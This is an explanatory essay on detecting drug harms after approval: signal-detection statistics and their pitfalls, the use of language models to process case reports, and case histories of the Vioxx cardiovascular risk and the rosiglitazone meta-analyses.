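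As in clinical trials, the drugs that stand out are not always the ones that injure the most people. Suppose a million people take the painkiller, and 10,000 of them would have had a heart attack that year anyway. If the drug raises the risk by 20%, it causes 2,000 more heart attacks but is hard to tell from a harmless drug. Another drug that raises the number of liver failures among a million users from 10 to 100 injures 90 people and is easy to spot.

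### Does screening find harms earlier?

EMA's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) tested a PRR rule on old reports in EudraVigilance. It covered 191 drugs whose product information had gained 532 adverse reactions between September 2003 and March 2007, and counted 405 of these reactions as medically important. It compared the date when the rule first flagged a reaction with the date when the usual methods had raised it.

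The rule flagged 217 of the 405 reactions (54%) an average of 2.45 years before the usual methods found them. It flagged another 79 later than those methods did, and it did not flag the remaining 109 during the study. Staff would have had to assess 1,561 flags to get the 217 early warnings, or about seven for each.

The 2.45 years is an upper limit on the time patients would have gained. It excludes the 188 reactions for which the rule gave no lead, and it doesn't account for the time needed to assess a signal after it is flagged. Some early flags would have rested on a few reports with little detail, which an assessor might reasonably have set aside. Still, a lead of this length in half the cases is a strong argument for screening, and the researchers recommended using it alongside the older methods.

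Candore and colleagues, most of whom work at EMA, asked how many known reactions the agency's current rule would flag. They used a list of 37,154 reactions from the product information of drugs that the EU approves centrally. With a minimum of five reports, the rule flagged 4,143 of the listed reactions, or 11%.

That figure understates how well the statistics work, because about 81% of the listed reactions had never appeared in a spontaneous report in EudraVigilance, so no formula could have found them there. The rule flagged 57% of the 7,256 reactions that had at least one report.

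Only 13.6% of the flags matched a reaction on the list. This share is slightly too low because the researchers counted every other flag as false, including any for real reactions not yet confirmed. When they looked only at reactions discovered after approval, the kind screening is meant to find, the rule flagged 26% of them, but only 4% of its flags were correct.

In the same test, lowering the threshold from five reports to three produced 15,826 more flags, of which 434 matched known reactions. That is 35 false flags for each correct one, which may be acceptable for a new drug that few people have taken. For thousands of older drugs, checking them would use up time that assessors need for better leads.

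### How one drug can hide another's harm

Because the expected number of reports comes from the whole database, many reports of a harm from one drug can hide the same harm in another, an effect called masking. Fusaroli and colleagues found an example in VigiBase, the WHO programme's database. Statins, which lower cholesterol, can cause rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, and account for 43% of all reports of it. This made rhabdomyolysis look common, so a moderate number of reports of it for any other drug seemed normal.

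One such drug was the antidepressant venlafaxine. By 2003 VigiBase held 15 reports of rhabdomyolysis with venlafaxine, fewer than the 23 expected, and an excess appeared only in 2010. When the researchers removed the statin reports of rhabdomyolysis, the 2003 figures became 14 reports against 6 expected, so masking had delayed the flag by seven years. The correction was easy in hindsight, but an analyst in 2003 would have had to think of removing the statin reports before having any reason to suspect venlafaxine.

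Differences between patients can also create an excess or conceal one. Fusaroli and colleagues recalculated several pairs after allowing for the likely cause:

| Drug and harm | Reports (expected) | Likely cause of the distortion | Reports (expected) after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polio vaccine and slow growth | 36 (11) | Small children get the vaccine and are also the group at risk of slow growth | 34 (31), children up to 2 years |
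| Insulin and stroke | 167 (114) | Diabetes raises the risk of stroke | 81 (166), patients treated for diabetes |
| Docetaxel, a cancer drug, and loss of pleasure | 886 (101) | A single court case probably produced most of the reports | 67 (97), without those reports |
| Finasteride, a drug taken mainly by men, and breast cancer | 59 (47) | Men rarely get breast cancer | 47 (1), men only |

The excess disappears in the first three pairs. The fourth shows a large excess that was not visible in the crude figures, though studies using patient registers have produced conflicting results on whether finasteride causes breast cancer.

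Publicity can have an even larger effect. Before 1999, VigiBase held one report of autism after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. In 1999, after a fraudulent study had linked the two, there were 42 reports, when 0.4 were expected. Confidence intervals do not correct for this effect because they only account for chance.

The opposite error is to dismiss a harm because the ratio is ordinary. VigiBase has slightly fewer reports than expected of abnormal sensitivity to sunlight with the asthma drug montelukast. The WHO programme's centre in Uppsala nevertheless identified a signal in 2009 after reading the 16 reports then available. The reports came from eight countries, and 15 named montelukast as the only suspected drug. The problem cleared up in four patients when they stopped taking montelukast, and it came back in two of them when they started again.

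### Testing thousands of pairs at once

Screening also produces false flags because it involves so many comparisons. If an analyst tests 100,000 pairs in which the drug has no effect on the harm, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval will be above 1 by chance in about 2.5% of them, or about 2,500 false flags. Shrinkage and a minimum number of reports remove many of these but do not guarantee any particular error rate. Using a 99% interval removes more but also misses some weak, real associations.

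Candore and colleagues showed that an increase in the number of reports can easily create flags by itself. When they added reports of non-serious reactions to the serious ones, the number of flags rose by 5.5%. They then shuffled the added reports so that each drug and each reaction appeared as often as before but in random combinations. The number of flags still rose by 4.4%.

### The flood of published studies

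Anyone can now download the FDA's reports and calculate these ratios in an afternoon. Fusaroli and colleagues describe an "explosion" of papers that use disproportionality alone to draw conclusions about cause. They blame public databases, the apparent simplicity of the calculations and the rise of large language models.

Many of these studies are poor. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Hammad, Naylor and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 100 such studies in which 78% did not clearly define the cases, the reactions or the comparison, and 32% did not state their threshold. Some of the signals were also wrong. Early analyses linked statins to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, but an FDA investigation and later studies of patients found no increase in risk. Others linked SGLT2 inhibitors, a group of diabetes drugs, to sudden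 kidney injury, but the link disappeared when researchers compared the drugs with an active alternative treatment instead of with everything in the database.

The mavacamten study shows how little such a paper can add, even though it is more careful than many and Wu and colleagues call their results hypotheses that need confirmation. They tested 955 reported terms and flagged 80. A leading result was a loss of the heart's pumping strength, but the American label already carried the FDA's most prominent type of warning about heart failure. One of the highest ratios, an ROR of about 1,500, was for obstructed blood flow out of the heart, a feature of the disease that mavacamten treats. Another paper had already searched the same database for the drug.

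An international group of specialists has responded with READUS-PV, a checklist of what authors should report about a disproportionality study. It should make bad methods easier to see, but authors can follow it in full and still publish a misleading ratio. Hammad and colleagues point out that nobody has yet shown that the checklist reduces false alarms. They want regulators to lead industry and universities in setting standards for which findings should be made public and what checks should come first.

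Those four authors all work for the drug company Takeda, and manufacturers have an obvious interest in fewer public alarms. Their examples of false alarms are sound. But a limit on what outsiders may publish would also hold back correct warnings, and it would leave early detection to the companies and agencies whose delays outsiders may want to expose. Requiring authors to read the underlying cases before they publish would remove many bad papers without those risks.

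### Machine learning and language models

Much of the useful information in a case report is in a free-text account of the event, which ratios don't include. In *"Artificial Intelligence" for Pharmacovigilance*, FDA officials Ball and Dal Pan (2022) reviewed attempts to process such text by computer. They compared systems by their F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a system finds most of the right items and makes few false identifications. In one company's test, scores ranged from 0.36 for picking out the sentences that described the adverse event to 0.91 for identifying the reporter's occupation. Another company's system scored 0.71 at judging whether the drug caused the event, measured against the judgments of the company's own experts.

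Ball and Dal Pan concluded that software could save time but that people had to check its output. The FDA was already using software to extract details such as a patient's age, and was working on removing duplicate reports. Those scores predate today's language models, so they are a poor guide to what software can do now.

More recent studies still concentrate on reading text. Schreier, Yazdani and colleagues, in *Application of Language Models for the Analysis of Adverse Drug Events*, reviewed 49 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. Of these, 33 dealt with detecting harms after approval, mostly by extracting drugs and reactions from doctors' notes, patient forums or social media. Only six of the 49 involved disproportionality analysis. Some models performed very well, but few researchers had tested theirs on data from elsewhere. There is good reason to think language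 models can turn free text into usable records, but much less evidence on whether they help regulators discover harms sooner. A study like EMA's test on old reports could answer that.

Regulators, companies and academics have meanwhile agreed on how to introduce these tools. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which has written guidance on drug safety since the 1980s, published *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* on 4 December 2025. The report discusses uses such as translating case reports, finding duplicates, judging causality and dismissing false flags.

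CIOMS's main advice is to match human oversight to the damage an error could do. A clumsy translation may waste a few minutes of an assessor's time, whereas a system that wrongly discards reports could hide a dangerous reaction from everyone. In its consultation draft, CIOMS distinguished decisions that a person and a machine make together from decisions that a machine makes alone and a person then checks. The working group kept to general principles because it expected detailed instructions to go out of date quickly.

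Language models could reduce several of the errors described above. They could group reports that coders filed under different terms for the same illness, or detect when hundreds of reports share the wording of one lawsuit. They could also read every case behind a flag, which assessors rarely have time to do. But the models can only use the reports that people send, and EudraVigilance had none for about 30,000 of the 37,154 reactions listed by Candore and colleagues.

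## Signals from a clinical trial: Vioxx, 1999 to 2004

Vioxx, a painkiller, raised the risk of heart attacks. Case reports were unlikely to reveal this because the people taking it were often old enough to be at risk of a heart attack anyway. The first strong sign came from a clinical trial in March 2000, ten months after the FDA approved the drug. Merck, the manufacturer, kept selling it for another four and a half years while the company, the FDA and outside researchers argued over what the trial meant. About 80 million people had taken Vioxx by the time Merck withdrew it on 30 September 2004.

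### The biological risk before approval

Older anti-inflammatory painkillers, such as ibuprofen and naproxen, block two forms of an enzyme, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain and inflammation, but blocking COX-1 weakens the stomach's protection against its own acid, so some patients develop ulcers and bleed. Merck developed Vioxx (rofecoxib) to block COX-2 alone.

This selectivity carried a possible risk to the heart. Platelets, the blood cells that start a clot, use COX-1 to make thromboxane, which promotes clotting. The body mainly uses COX-2 to make prostacyclin, which counteracts clotting. A drug that lowers prostacyclin but leaves thromboxane alone could therefore make clots more likely. According to *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005), Merck's own account of the case, studies before approval showed that Vioxx reduced prostacyclin production. Merck included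 the finding in its 1998 application to the FDA.

Some of Merck's scientists had worried about clots earlier. Berman, in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*, quotes e-mails from February 1997 that later emerged in lawsuits. Briggs Morrison warned that if a trial barred patients from taking aspirin, those on Vioxx would "get more thrombotic events" (harm from clots). Alise Reicin suggested leaving out people with heart disease so that a difference between the groups "would not be evident". Berman is a severe critic of Merck and chose the e-mails to make a case, but they show that the company's scientists took the risk seriously.

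The trials before approval did not confirm the worry. In eight trials with about 5,400 arthritis patients, the relative risk of a serious clotting event, such as a heart attack or stroke, was 0.92 compared with older painkillers. The confidence interval ran from 0.50 to 1.67, so the data could not rule out an increase of two-thirds. In 1998 Merck set up panels of outside specialists to review suspected clotting events in later trials without knowing which drug the patient had taken. The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999.

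### The VIGOR trial

Merck designed the Vioxx Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research trial (VIGOR) to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach than naproxen. The trial enrolled 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. For a median of nine months, half took 50 mg of Vioxx a day, twice the highest dose recommended for long-term use, and half took a standard dose of naproxen. Merck excluded people who took aspirin because aspirin damages the stomach and would have made the two drugs harder to compare. The exclusion also kept out many of the patients most likely to have a heart attack.

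The results arrived in March 2000. Patients on Vioxx had 54% fewer ulcers, perforations and bleeds than patients on naproxen. But 45 patients on Vioxx had a confirmed clotting event, compared with 19 on naproxen, a relative risk of 2.38 (confidence interval 1.39 to 4.00). Heart attacks accounted for most of the difference, with 20 on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen. The difference began to appear after about a month.

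Readers of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published the trial that November, could easily have missed this. The paper reported the stomach results as the risk on Vioxx relative to naproxen, but the heart attack results as the risk on naproxen relative to Vioxx, which was 0.2. It also left out three heart attacks in the Vioxx group. In December 2005, during the litigation over the drug, the editors published an "expression of concern", a formal notice that they doubted the article's accuracy. They wrote that at least two of the authors had known about the three heart attacks.

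The authors replied that the missing cases did not affect their conclusions. Leaving out three of the 20 heart attacks lowered the relative risk only from 5 to 4.25, so the omission hid little of the danger. The FDA had the full count by early 2001, as did the editors, according to Berman. The paper's explanation of the result probably misled doctors more, and it reached many of them because the journal sold 929,000 reprints, mostly to Merck.

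### Did naproxen protect the heart?

VIGOR had no placebo group, so nobody could tell from the trial alone whether Vioxx had caused heart attacks or naproxen had prevented them. Merck argued that naproxen had prevented them, and had some evidence. At the dose used in VIGOR, naproxen stops platelets clumping almost as thoroughly as aspirin does, and the effect lasts from one dose to the next. The older painkillers ibuprofen and diclofenac have a weaker or shorter-lived effect. In a trial of 464 people treated for a heart attack, the painkiller flurbiprofen had cut the risk of another heart attack by 71%.

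Merck's best evidence came from two trials of 25 mg of Vioxx against placebo in people with early Alzheimer's disease or mild memory problems. By September 2000, the relative risk of a clotting event was 0.85 (0.53 to 1.35). That result would have been very unlikely if Vioxx more than doubled the risk at this lower dose.

The naproxen explanation required an implausibly large effect. If Vioxx was harmless, naproxen must have prevented 58% of clotting events and 80% of heart attacks, whereas aspirin prevents about 30% of heart attacks. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (Jüni, Nartey and colleagues, 2004) later pooled 11 observational studies of naproxen and found a 14% reduction in heart attacks, with larger effects in the studies that Merck had funded. A 14% reduction would make a harmless drug look 1.16 times as risky as naproxen, but the trial found five times the risk of heart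 attack with Vioxx.

Merck replied that the confidence interval in VIGOR was wide enough to include an effect the size of aspirin's. This is correct for clotting events as a whole. At the lower end of the interval, 1.39, naproxen would have had to prevent only 28% of them. But this explanation required both that naproxen worked as well as aspirin and that the rest of the observed difference was due to chance.

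Edward Scolnick, who ran Merck's research laboratories, wrote in March 2000 that the heart risk was "clearly there". In January 2001 he told the chief executive that it was impossible to prove the company's explanation that naproxen accounted for the whole difference. Morrison called the company's analysis "wishful thinking" that August.

### The trial that Merck did not run

Researchers could have tested the explanation directly by comparing naproxen or Vioxx with placebo and counting heart attacks. A trial has about an 80% chance of detecting a doubled risk once 65 events have occurred. At the rates later seen in people taking Vioxx or placebo for bowel polyps, reaching 65 events would take about 5,600 patient-years, for example 2,800 people followed for two years. VIGOR had enrolled nearly three times that many people.

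Arthritis patients need pain relief, so keeping them on placebo for years would be hard to justify. Merck considered comparing Vioxx with an older painkiller instead, but such a trial could not have shown whether Vioxx was riskier than no drug. It also considered a trial in people with unstable heart disease, but rejected it because Vioxx might make these patients bleed or retain fluid, and because they would all need aspirin, which could hide the effect.

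Merck eventually decided to combine the heart data from three placebo-controlled trials testing whether Vioxx prevented bowel polyps, prostate cancer or the return of bowel cancer. Together the trials were to include more than 25,000 people. The first began in 2000, before the VIGOR results, but the other two began only in 2002 and 2003. Merck did not finish the plan for combining the data until October 2002.

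Internal documents suggest that Merck also had a commercial motive. According to Berman, Merck discussed a dedicated heart trial in 2000 but feared it would send the "wrong signal" about the company's confidence in Vioxx, and saw no "compelling marketing need" for one. The scientific objections were reasonable, but they do not explain why Merck took more than two years to settle on a plan when it had a best-selling drug and an unexplained fivefold difference in heart attacks.

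### The advisory meeting and the new label

On 8 February 2001 the FDA asked a committee of outside experts what to do about VIGOR. Merck wanted the label to show the stomach benefit and to list rheumatoid arthritis as an approved use. The agency's reviewer, Shari Targum, had written that the naproxen explanation was "not supported by any prospective placebo-controlled trials with naproxen". She added that naproxen would be the better choice for the heart whichever explanation was right.

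The committee concluded that VIGOR alone could not show how much of the difference came from each drug. It recommended putting the figures on the label and letting doctors interpret them. None of its members proposed withdrawing Vioxx, and they did not press for a heart trial.

One member, the cardiologist Steven Nissen, changed his position within months. In August 2001 he and two colleagues published a review of the trials that called a dedicated heart trial "mandatory". *The sad story of Vioxx, and what we should learn from it* (Karha and Topol, 2004) summarises one of the review's arguments, that patients on Vioxx in VIGOR had heart attacks at a rate of 0.74% a year, compared with 0.52% among people taking placebo in several unrelated trials. This comparison is weak because the VIGOR patients had rheumatoid arthritis, which itself raises the risk of heart disease, but VIGOR was reason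 enough to call for a heart trial without it.

The new label appeared in April 2002, fourteen months after the meeting. It gave the heart results from VIGOR and the Alzheimer's trials, stated that their significance was unknown, and advised caution in patients with narrowed heart arteries. It also advised against long-term use of the 50 mg dose. The FDA had no power to impose the wording until 2007. Berman blames Merck's resistance for the delay, while Merck says that the agency kept asking for new analyses and that the company supplied them until the end of 2001.

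Meanwhile, researchers were using medical and insurance records to compare heart attacks among people who took different painkillers. The five studies that Karha and Topol list found relative risks from 1.0 to 3.15. The two highest figures for heart attacks or heart deaths were for doses above 25 mg. Merck dismissed the studies as flawed. Patients who choose different painkillers may differ in other ways, but Merck was relying on similar studies to argue that naproxen protected the heart.

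### A missed pattern and the APPROVe trial

In the Alzheimer's trials, which ended in 2003, the relative risk of clotting events changed over time. In the first 18 months, half as many patients on Vioxx as on placebo had clotting events, but after that, more patients on Vioxx than on placebo had them. If the relative risk had been constant, a change this large would have occurred by chance only about 1% of the time. The overall relative risk of 1.01 looked reassuring because it averaged the two periods.

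Merck looked for the same pattern in all its trials combined, did not find it, and concluded that the pattern was a coincidence. But the combined data covered about 19,300 patient-years in more than 32,000 people, an average of roughly seven months each, so they were poorly suited to revealing a risk that appeared after a year and a half. In the Alzheimer's trials, 36 patients had also died while taking Vioxx, compared with 19 taking placebo. Clots were involved in 11 of the Vioxx deaths and 5 of the placebo deaths. Merck saw no particular cause of death that would point to the drug.

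The next large placebo-controlled trial found a late increase in clotting events, but not the same reversal. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) describes this trial, Adenomatous Polyp Prevention on Vioxx (APPROVe), which was the first of the three that Merck planned to combine. It assigned 2,586 people who had had bowel polyps removed to take 25 mg of Vioxx or a placebo daily for three years. Outside specialists again confirmed the clotting events.

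| Patients with confirmed clotting events | Vioxx | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's trials, first 18 months | 16 | 32 |
| Alzheimer's trials, after 18 months | 26 | 16 |
| APPROVe, first 18 months | 22 | 20 |
| APPROVe, after 18 months | 24 | 6 |

Over the whole of APPROVe, 46 patients on Vioxx and 26 on placebo had such an event, a relative risk of 1.92 (1.19 to 3.11). That is about seven extra events per 1,000 people treated for a year. The board monitoring patients' safety recommended stopping the trial about two months early, and Merck withdrew the drug worldwide. Langton, Hankey and Eikelboom (2004) recount in *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* that three weeks before the withdrawal, Merck had faxed Australian doctors a letter reassuring them that Vioxx was safe for the heart.

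Merck emphasised that the risk had risen only after 18 months. But the researchers chose that cutoff after seeing the results, and the relative risk for the first 18 months was 1.18, with a confidence interval from 0.64 to 2.15. APPROVe therefore did not show that short-term use was safe. It also does not fully explain why the groups in VIGOR separated within weeks. The higher dose in VIGOR, a modest protective effect of naproxen and chance could each have contributed.

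### Was the harm visible by 2000?

Jüni and colleagues tested this with a cumulative meta-analysis, which adds trials in the order their results became available and recalculates the combined result each time. They included 18 trials that compared Vioxx with placebo or another painkiller in patients with arthritis or back pain, with heart attacks as the main outcome. Many of the figures came from FDA files. By the end of 2000, the trials covered 20,742 patients and 52 heart attacks, and the relative risk of heart attack with Vioxx was 2.30. Jüni and colleagues concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier.

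Merck's pooled analysis of September 2000 covered more than 28,000 patients and found no excess of cardiovascular events compared with placebo or painkillers other than naproxen. Unlike Jüni and colleagues, Merck counted heart attacks, strokes and deaths from vascular causes together, which diluted the increase in heart attacks because strokes had not increased in the arthritis trials. Merck also kept the naproxen trials separate, whereas Jüni and colleagues combined all the comparison groups.

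The second choice, whether to separate naproxen from the other comparators, largely determined the answer. Separating it allows for the possibility that naproxen protects the heart, but leaves too few events in the other trials to detect a moderate harm. Combining the groups gives a clear result only if naproxen's effect is small. Jüni and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the comparison groups, but with only 64 heart attacks in total, they could easily have missed one. The relative risk they found for Vioxx against placebo alone was 1.04, with a confidence interval from 0.34 to 3.12.

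Their result also depended heavily on VIGOR. Before they added it, their trials had 16 heart attacks in total and showed no sign of a difference. VIGOR added another 24. They left out the Alzheimer's trials, the largest body of placebo-controlled data at the time, because those patients did not have arthritis. The case against the naproxen explanation therefore depends more on the separate studies showing that naproxen's benefit was small than on their pooled trials.

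In a 2009 study, Joseph Ross and colleagues tested a claim that Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, had made to the Senate in November 2004. According to Medical Xpress (2009), he testified that before APPROVe the combined trials had shown no difference in confirmed heart events between Vioxx and placebo. Ross and colleagues avoided the naproxen problem by using only placebo-controlled trials. They obtained data on individual patients from 30 trials with 20,152 people, and counted anyone who had died or whose doctor had reported a clotting event.

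| Data available by | Jüni and colleagues: heart attacks, all comparison groups | Ross and colleagues: clotting events or deaths, placebo only |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2000 | 2.30 (1.22 to 4.33) | 2.18 (0.93 to 5.81) |
| June 2001 | | 1.35 (1.00 to 1.96) |
| End of 2001 | 2.24 (1.24 to 4.02) | |
| April 2002 | | 1.39 (1.07 to 1.80) |
| September 2004 | | 1.43 (1.16 to 1.76) |

Merck responded that Ross and colleagues had "used flawed methods and reached incorrect conclusions". According to MDedge's *Was Rofecoxib CV Risk Evident in 2001?*, all the authors had consulted for people suing the company. That is a reason to check their choices, and the choice of outcome mattered. Counting deaths from every cause avoids disputes over why someone died, but it includes deaths that may have been unrelated to clots, such as most of the extra deaths in the Alzheimer's trials. Gilmartin's claim concerned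 confirmed heart events, so the two statements do not strictly contradict each other.

Repeated testing is another problem for both studies. If an analyst tests accumulating data five times, each time accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm, the overall risk rises to about 14%. A result that only just reaches the usual threshold, as in June 2001, is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. Researchers also chose Vioxx because they already knew it was harmful. The same method applied to every drug on the market would flag some harmless ones, and neither study measured how many.

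These objections weaken the claim that the trials had proved harm by 2000 or 2001, but they do not excuse the failure to look for it. Six of the trials that Ross and colleagues used, which accounted for 36% of the patients in placebo-controlled trials before APPROVe, had never been published. Outsiders could not have done the calculation at the time, and those who had the data stood to lose a product that earned $2.5 billion in 2003.

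### How many people did Vioxx harm?

Graham testified at the same Senate hearing as Gilmartin (*Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*). He worked in the FDA's drug safety office and had led a study of 1.39 million patients of Kaiser Permanente, an American health insurer and hospital group. The study's main result was a threefold risk of heart attack and sudden cardiac death at high doses, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*. An early version estimated that there were over 27,000 more cases in the United States between 1999 and 2003 than if Vioxx patients had taken celecoxib, a rival COX-2 drug.

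At the hearing Graham gave a much higher estimate of 88,000 to 139,000 Americans with heart attacks or strokes caused by the drug (California Healthline, *FDA Researcher Who Raised Concerns About Vioxx, Other Medications Feared Losing Job*). He based this on the relative risks in Merck's trials. He thought 30% to 40% of those affected had probably died, which would mean between 26,000 and 55,600 deaths (Los Angeles Times, 2004). One of his superiors at the FDA disputed the figures at the hearing.

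Such an estimate multiplies the number of users by their normal risk of a heart attack and by the increase due to the drug, so an error in any of the three produces a proportional error in the estimate. Jüni and colleagues showed how much the normal risk matters by comparing patients in the trials with Vioxx users in Tennessee's public insurance programme for people on low incomes, who had heart attacks eight times as often. If Vioxx raised the risk by the same proportion in both groups, it would cause one extra heart attack a year for every 556 trial patients but one for every 70 patients in Tennessee.

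*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, a 2026 study of whether British health records could have revealed the risk early, mentions a possible 1.3 million extra heart attacks and strokes worldwide. That figure applies APPROVe's excess of 16 per 1,000 patients to all 80 million users, but the excess built up over as long as three years, and many users must have taken the drug for much less time.

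The number of deaths is the least certain part of Graham's estimate. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* estimates about 100,000 heart attacks in the United States, which is within his range, but only 10,000 deaths. In APPROVe, six of the 46 Vioxx patients with a confirmed event (13%) died of it, though trial patients were healthier than many ordinary users and were closely monitored by doctors. The evidence supports an estimate of tens of thousands of serious injuries in the United States, but not a precise number of deaths.

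### The lawsuits and the other COX-2 drugs

In November 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American injury claims, without admitting fault. Some observers had expected the litigation to cost $10 billion to $15 billion. The lawsuits also made public the internal e-mails and unpublished trial data that provide much of the evidence about what Merck knew.

Evidence soon suggested that the whole group of drugs had a problem. In a trial of celecoxib for preventing bowel polyps, patients on the drug had 2.3 times the risk of a heart attack, stroke or similar event of those on placebo, and the US National Cancer Institute suspended the trial. Two related drugs, parecoxib and valdecoxib, raised the risk in people recovering from heart bypass surgery. Yet an earlier trial of celecoxib in 8,059 arthritis patients had found almost the same rate of heart problems as with ibuprofen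 or diclofenac.

Ibuprofen and diclofenac may carry some risk themselves, which would reconcile these results. Bresalier and colleagues raised this possibility in 2005, and a later review, *Cardiovascular Risk of Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs*, describes how VIGOR and subsequent studies led doctors to reassess the older painkillers too. This weakens part of Merck's defence. The company had taken comfort from finding no difference between Vioxx and painkillers other than naproxen, but a drug can cause heart attacks and still appear no riskier than a comparison drug that also causes them.

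### Where the time went

Vioxx was on the market for 64 months, which divide as follows:

| Period | Months | Main cause of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Approval to first VIGOR results (May 1999 to March 2000) | 10 | The trial was still running |
| VIGOR results to advisory meeting (to February 2001) | 11 | Merck's application and the FDA's review |
| Meeting to new label (to April 2002) | 14 | Further analyses and negotiation over wording |
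| New label to withdrawal (to September 2004) | 29 | Waiting for long placebo-controlled trials |

Better reporting by doctors would have done little to shorten these periods. Merck and the FDA both knew about the excess of heart attacks from March 2000. The remaining delay came from disagreement over its cause and the lack of a trial that could settle the question.

The delay is hardest to defend in the two years before the new label. The FDA and Merck could have warned patients with heart disease in 2000 without first settling whether Vioxx harmed the heart or naproxen protected it, because naproxen was the safer choice for these patients' hearts either way. They could also have advised against long-term use of the higher dose then, while leaving Vioxx available to people with a high risk of stomach bleeding.

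Whether Merck could have withdrawn the drug much sooner is less certain. A large heart trial begun in early 2001 would have needed time to recruit patients, and if the risk at ordinary doses took 18 months to appear, clear results might not have come before 2003. Withdrawing the drug then would have cut about a year from the final 29 months. Acting earlier would have meant withdrawing or restricting Vioxx based on VIGOR and the biology, while the placebo-controlled trials still showed no overall increase in confirmed events.

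## Signals from pooled trials: the case of rosiglitazone

Merck withdrew Vioxx after a placebo-controlled trial showed the harm, but no trial ever settled whether rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug sold as Avandia, causes heart attacks. Researchers suspected that it did after pooling the results of dozens of trials, most of them small and none designed to count heart attacks. Statisticians who applied different methods to nearly the same data got different answers. In 2010 the EU suspended the drug and the United States restricted it. The FDA began lifting its restrictions in 2013, but the drug never returned to the EU market.

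### Approval on blood sugar alone

Rosiglitazone makes the body more sensitive to insulin, and the FDA approved it in May 1999 because it lowers blood sugar. Controlling blood sugar protects small blood vessels, such as those in the eyes and kidneys. But most people with diabetes die of heart attacks, strokes and other cardiovascular diseases, and the trials before approval were too small to show how the drug affected the risk of these.

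Rosiglitazone caused concern early because it raised LDL ("bad") cholesterol and made some patients retain fluid, which can bring on heart failure. In 1999 John Buse, a diabetes specialist at the University of North Carolina, warned the FDA and several medical conferences that it might harm the heart. The following year, according to the review *Thiazolidinediones*, European regulators asked for a long-term study of heart disease and deaths in patients taking it. This became the RECORD trial.

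The manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), also pooled its existing trials. The Senate Finance Committee's *Staff Report on GlaxoSmithKline and the Diabetes Drug Avandia* (2010) gives hazard ratios for myocardial ischaemia of 1.29 in a 2005 analysis of 11,586 patients and 1.31 in a 2006 analysis of 14,237 patients. Myocardial ischaemia is a shortage of blood to the heart muscle and includes angina as well as heart attacks. A hazard ratio compares how quickly events occur in two groups and can be read much like a relative risk. The staff report calls these studies observational, but the patients came from clinical trials.

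GSK gave its analysis to the FDA in 2006 and posted it on the company's website, where it attracted little notice. The FDA began its own analysis. Most doctors and patients first heard of a possible heart attack risk in May 2007, when two outside researchers published another analysis.

### The 2007 meta-analysis

The outsiders were Steven Nissen, the cardiologist who had called for a dedicated heart trial of Vioxx, and his colleague Kathy Wolski. GSK had offered Nissen data on individual patients only if a company statistician did the analysis, and he refused. Their 2007 paper, *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction*, relied instead on published papers, FDA documents and summaries on GSK's public register of trials. Of the 35 trials they took from the register, 26 had never appeared in a journal.

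Nissen and Wolski found 48 trials that lasted more than 24 weeks and had a randomly assigned comparison group. They excluded six that reported no heart attacks or cardiovascular deaths. In the other 42, researchers had assigned 15,560 patients to rosiglitazone and 12,283 to a placebo or other diabetes drugs.

| | Rosiglitazone | Comparison | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
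| Heart attacks | 86 | 72 | 1.43 (1.03 to 1.98) |
| Cardiovascular deaths | 39 | 22 | 1.64 (0.98 to 2.74) |

When events are this rare, an odds ratio is almost the same as a relative risk, so the first result means about 43% more heart attacks. Nissen and Wolski acknowledged that reclassifying a few events could change the results. In most of the trials, no independent experts had checked the diagnoses.

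### How rare events make the answer depend on the method

Adding up the patients from all the trials gives the opposite impression. Heart attacks occurred in 0.55% of those on rosiglitazone (86 of 15,560) and 0.59% of the others (72 of 12,283). But the trials differed in length and in the share of patients who received rosiglitazone. ADOPT, one of the largest, followed patients for about four years, and only a third of them received the drug. The five trials from the FDA application were much shorter, and 71% of their patients received it. The comparison patients therefore came disproportionately from a long trial, in which they had more time to have a heart attack. To avoid this distortion, analysts compare the groups within each trial and then average the results.

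That average is hard to calculate when a trial has almost no events. Suppose 400 people take the drug and 100 take a placebo, and the only heart attack occurs in someone on the drug. The odds ratio is infinite because the calculation divides by zero. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to each of the four counts (people with and without a heart attack in each group). The odds ratio is then 1.5/399.5 divided by 0.5/100.5, or about 0.75. The trial then counts as evidence that the drug protects the heart, although its only heart attack was in the drug group. If the analyst instead adds 0.8 to each of the drug group's counts and 0.2 to each of the placebo group's, in proportion to the groups' sizes, the odds ratio is about 2.3.

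Nissen and Wolski used the Peto method, which doesn't need such additions. It compares the number of events in each trial's drug group with the number expected if the drug had no effect. In the example, 80% of the patients took the drug, so 0.8 events were expected in the drug group and 1 was observed, an excess of 0.2. The analyst adds up the excesses from all the trials and converts the total into an odds ratio, allowing for the amount of information in each trial. The method works well for rare events but can be inaccurate when the groups differ greatly in size, as they did in many of these trials.

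Some trials have no events in either group. If 200 people take the drug, 200 take a placebo and nobody has a heart attack, the risk is probably low in both groups, but the trial provides no information about the ratio between them. The Peto method gives such a trial no weight. An analyst can include it by averaging risk differences instead. The risk difference is the percentage of people who have a heart attack on the drug minus the percentage on placebo. In this trial it is zero, so including the trial pulls the average towards no effect.

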